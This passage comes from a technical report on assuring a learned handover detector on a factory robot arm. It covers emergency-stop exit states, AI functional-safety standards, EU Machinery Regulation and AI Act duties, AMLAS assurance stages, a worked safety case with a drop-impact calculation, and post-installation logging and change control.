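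The arm then needs something safe to do. Stopping is the obvious choice, but Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping an action midway can create risks of its own, and advises engineers to define approved exit states. At the bench, these might be:

| What the arm is doing | Exit | Danger of a plain stop |
|---|---|---|
| Moving with an empty gripper | Stop, then yield to a push | The arm may pin or block someone |
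| Carrying a part | Stop with the gripper closed | The part falls if the gripper needs power to hold it |
| Holding out a part | Keep still and keep hold until the worker presses a release button | The worker tugs at a part that won't come free |
| Pressing a part into the fixture | Stop pressing and back off slowly | A trapped hand stays clamped |

The arm needs motor power to back off, so an emergency stop that cuts the power at once and locks the brakes would leave the worker's hand trapped. The controller should normally back the arm off before cutting the power, and the worker needs a way to move the arm by hand when the power is off.

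The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has similar requirements. A piece that the machine holds must not fall. An emergency stop must halt the dangerous process without creating additional risks, and must trigger protective movements where necessary.

A robot that balances on two legs can't simply cut its power, because it would fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO is writing a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, which also covers four-legged robots and wheeled ones that have to balance. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that the project was approved in May 2025, with publication planned for about May 2028. Until the standard is published, the designer of a humanoid has to justify a safe exit without a dedicated standard.

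A fallback that moves the robot can also do harm. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian because it pulled over when it should have stayed still. At the bench, backing away from the fixture is safe only if nobody's arm is behind the gripper, so the retreat should be short, slow and subject to the same force cap.

Gill-Lakhowal suggests a test for robots whose permission to act can be withdrawn. The tester withdraws permission at random points and compares the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. The same test suits a detector fallback. The random points should include the awkward moment when the worker has taken half the weight of the part.

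### What the AI standards add

TR 5469 is guidance. Nemko Digital, a certification company's AI service, points out that a technical report contains no mandatory requirements, so nobody can certify a detector as meeting it.

The report's most useful idea is to sort AI techniques into three classes. Engineers can develop and review a Class I technique under existing functional-safety standards. A Class II technique doesn't fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and find methods to show it has them. For Class III, no such methods are known. A short rule with thresholds on force and depth could plausibly count as Class I even if the thresholds were set by training. A network with 840 inputs would be Class II at best. The report also grades the AI's influence, from making decisions inside a safety function down to having no effect on one.

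A successor, TS 22440, will contain actual requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1 as covering AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI tools for developing safety functions. Engineers are meant to use it with existing functional-safety standards, so it won't replace ISO 13849-1. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will contain worked examples, and its project listing shows a committee draft whose comment period closed in April 2026. An engineer writing a safety case in late 2026 can borrow the structure of these documents but can't yet claim compliance with a finished specification.

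### What European law requires from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) notes that there is no transition period.

Several of its duties affect a learned detector directly. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A frozen detector easily meets this rule, but one that adapts to each worker's pushes during the shift would be hard to defend.

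The approval route is less clear. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need third-party assessment. Two of them are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving".

Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers frozen models too, because an adaptive process produced their behaviour. Intertek sells certification, so it gains from this broad reading. Gowling WLG likewise expects any machine that uses machine learning for a safety function to need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. The wording gives some support to a narrow reading that excludes frozen models. "Self-evolving" describes a frozen detector poorly, and the Regulation elsewhere refers to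 the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which suggests change after sale. But the narrow reading is a risky basis for a product. The broad reading would also cover a human-readable rule if training set its thresholds.

Even under the narrow reading, a manufacturer would probably need a notified body if its learned detector falls under Part B of the same annex. Part B includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect the presence of people. According to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), manufacturers can approve Part B products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that no harmonised standards for AI are available under the Regulation yet.

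Better guidance is coming. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, lists a sheet on the two machine-learning categories. IBF Solutions, which advises manufacturers on machinery safety, expects the European Commission to publish its official guide in the last quarter of 2026 and links to draft chapters dated 18 October.

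The AI Act's main technical requirements no longer apply directly to machines. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery to the part of the Act that leaves such requirements to sector laws. The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on risk management, data, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and incident reports. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

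The same amendment clarified which AI counts as a safety component. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that AI used only for convenience, automation or quality control doesn't count, but AI whose failure could endanger people does. The handover detector may not perform a safety function under the Machinery Regulation, because deciding when to open the gripper is part of the task. But it could still be a safety component under the AI Act, because a false release can drop a part on someone's foot. If a padded tray removes that danger, the manufacturer has a good argument that the detector isn't a safety component.

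The European Trade Union Confederation objects to the delay, arguing in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that AI safety components in machines lack AI-specific legal protection until the new requirements arrive. That is slightly too strong, since the Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving machines to stay within their defined task and movement space and to record safety-related decisions. But the regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data, where the failures of learned contact detectors often start.

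### Whether any of them demands a readable rule

None of these laws and standards requires an interpretable detector. The closest provision in the European Union's Machinery Regulation applies to self-evolving machines. Where relevant, these machines must communicate to operators what they are going to do "and why". A light that signals "handing over, waiting for your grip" might satisfy this requirement even if the detector's internal rule is opaque.

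The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output and use it properly. The new machinery requirements will have to reflect this by 2028. A clear report of the kind of contact, with instructions and known error rates, could plausibly meet the transparency requirement. TR 5469 discusses transparency and explainability as properties that affect risk, but does not require them.

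A readable rule still makes some duties easier to meet. For example, an assessor who can read it is easier to convince that the manufacturer has fixed the rule's limits.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published the guidance in 2021. It has six stages, shown here for the detector that reports "worker has taken the part":

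1. Scope the assurance. The engineer describes the system, its surroundings and the detector's role, and decides which safety requirements fall to the detector. Here the requirement is that the gripper stays closed unless the worker can hold the part.
2. Set the requirements for the model. The engineer turns this into measurable performance and robustness, such as one false release in 6,000 handovers, with gloves or bare hands, for parts up to two kilograms. Someone who knows the work then checks that these numbers would satisfy the first requirement.
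3. Manage the data. The team specifies what makes the recordings relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. It then collects separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. Train the model. The developers choose a design, tune it with the first two sets and log their decisions, including the designs they rejected.
5. Verify the model. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the finished model on recordings that the developers have never seen. They can add formal checks.
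6. Deploy it. The team installs the detector, tests it in realistic scenarios on the real arm, and plans how the system will notice and tolerate wrong outputs.

At each stage, the team uses a template to write one part of the safety argument and collects the evidence for it. If a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. For instance, if verification shows that the detector misreads gloved hands, the team returns to stage 3, because the recordings from that stage probably contain too few gloves.

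AMLAS structures the argument but doesn't set an acceptable error rate or the number of volunteers. It was written mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use, so it fits a frozen detector better than one that keeps learning. Under AMLAS, interpretability is a safety requirement only where the engineer can link it to a safety outcome.

The method also depends on the whole-system hazard analysis it starts from. If nobody lists "worker pulls a finger free" as a hazard there, the team could complete all six stages and still install a detector that makes the robot drop the part when this happens.

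### A short safety case for the handover

The top claim is that, at this bench, a wrongly timed release during a handover doesn't expose anyone to an unacceptable risk of injury. It rests on these assumptions:

- Parts weigh at most two kilograms and have no sharp edges.
- One worker at a time takes parts, about 60 an hour, and wears safety shoes.
- The gripper, tray and software are the versions that the team tested.

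Five sub-claims support it. The last column marks what a readable detector rule contributes:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | From a readable rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. During a handover, the gripper can open only within 3 cm of the padded tray | Assessment of the position check to the required PL, with fault tests | No |
| 2. A part that falls 3 cm can't seriously hurt a hand on the tray | Calculation and drop tests | No |
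| 3. The detector opens the gripper only for a firm grasp | Review against a list of grasps and bumps, then handovers with new people | The review, but not the error rate |
| 4. If a signal fails or leaves the tested range, the gripper stays closed | Fault injection and tests of the release button | Partly: the rule names the signals it needs |
| 5. The bench stays as tested | Logs, drift checks and reviews of changes | Partly: the rule shows which condition changed |

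For the second sub-claim, the engineer can set the energy of the fall equal to the energy stored in the compressed tissue and pad:

*m* · *g* · (*h* + *x*) = ½ · *k* · *x*²

Here *m* is the mass of the part, *h* is the drop, *x* is the compression and *k* is the combined stiffness. If a hand lies on a hard tray, a two-kilogram part that falls 3 centimetres presses on it with a peak force of about 320 newtons, using ISO's hand stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. That is above the brief-impact limit of 280 newtons. A pad with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre reduces the peak to about 120 newtons, below even the clamping limit. The pad compresses by 12 millimetres, so it has to be thicker than that. ISO's limits apply to contact with a robot rather than falling parts, so they are only a rough guide here, and the team should confirm the result with drop tests.

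The third sub-claim can give the safety case only limited support. The probing gripper of Li and colleagues uses a good, readable rule, and a reviewer can check that an accidental brush of the fingers doesn't trigger it. But the gripper would fail about 1.5 times an hour, which is 150 times the rate the bench can tolerate. The case therefore has to rely on the position check and the pad.

The argument is weakest between the first two sub-claims. The position check controls where the gripper opens, but the part can still land elsewhere. A worker might be pulling the part sideways with two fingers when the gripper releases it above the tray, then drop it a moment later past the edge of the bench. If one failure in 100 ended this way, a part would fall to the floor about every 67 hours.

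The team has to watch new people take parts and count how many land outside the tray, because it can't work out that number from the rule. It may then have to enlarge the tray or raise its rim.

A safety assessor could also reasonably ask why the bench needs a handover at all. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to eliminate hazards where possible before adding protective measures, and a robot that can hold a part 3 centimetres above a tray can usually set it down there. A part that has to reach the worker in a particular orientation might justify a handover, but saving a second per part probably wouldn't.

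### Keep the case true after installation

The Machinery Regulation requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded after sale, which must stay available for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must stay available for one year. The machine must also identify its installed safety software and collect evidence of any change to it.

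These legal records exist only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The union confederation wants workers' safety representatives to be able to trace a failure too. The Regulation's logging rules don't give them that right, but a factory can offer it voluntarily.

The log should include the signals as well as the detector's reports, because a missed collision produces no report. Fourteen signals at 1,000 readings a second, with four bytes per reading, fill about 400 gigabytes in a working year of 2,000 hours, which is cheap enough to store in full. If the detector is a readable rule, the log can also store the value of each condition at each release. The factory also has to keep the exact version of the weights if the detector is a network.

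The same log can reveal drift, the gradual change in signals caused by gear wear or new work habits. At the tolerated rate of one missed grasp in 50, a shift of 480 handovers should contain about ten tugs at a closed gripper. By chance, 19 or more would occur in only about one shift in 200, so 19 is a reasonable threshold for an inspection. If the miss rate doubled, roughly half of all shifts would reach it.

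False releases are too rare for this method, at a target of one in 100 hours. The engineer can instead track the margin by which each release met its conditions, and investigate if the margins shrink.

Planned changes need a rule of their own, agreed in advance:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Heavier part | Model of the load, drop calculation, force measurement and handover trials |
| New gripper fingers | Force measurement and all handover tests, since both the grip and the signal change |
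| New threshold in a readable rule | Effect on delay, replay of recorded events and trials near the new threshold |
| Retrained network | AMLAS from stage 3, with fresh verification recordings |

The fresh recordings matter because a verification set becomes a weaker test once the developers know which recordings the old network got wrong and can tune the new one to pass them.

The law covers fewer changes than this table does. Under the Regulation, a *substantial modification* is one that the manufacturer didn't foresee and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either extra measures for stability or strength, or new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the safety controls. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A retrained detector that misses twice as many hands might invalidate the safety case but require neither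 kind of measure, and so fall outside the definition.

A factory with 50 benches should therefore try a new version on one bench first. The new version should run silently alongside the old one while the engineer examines every event where the two disagree.
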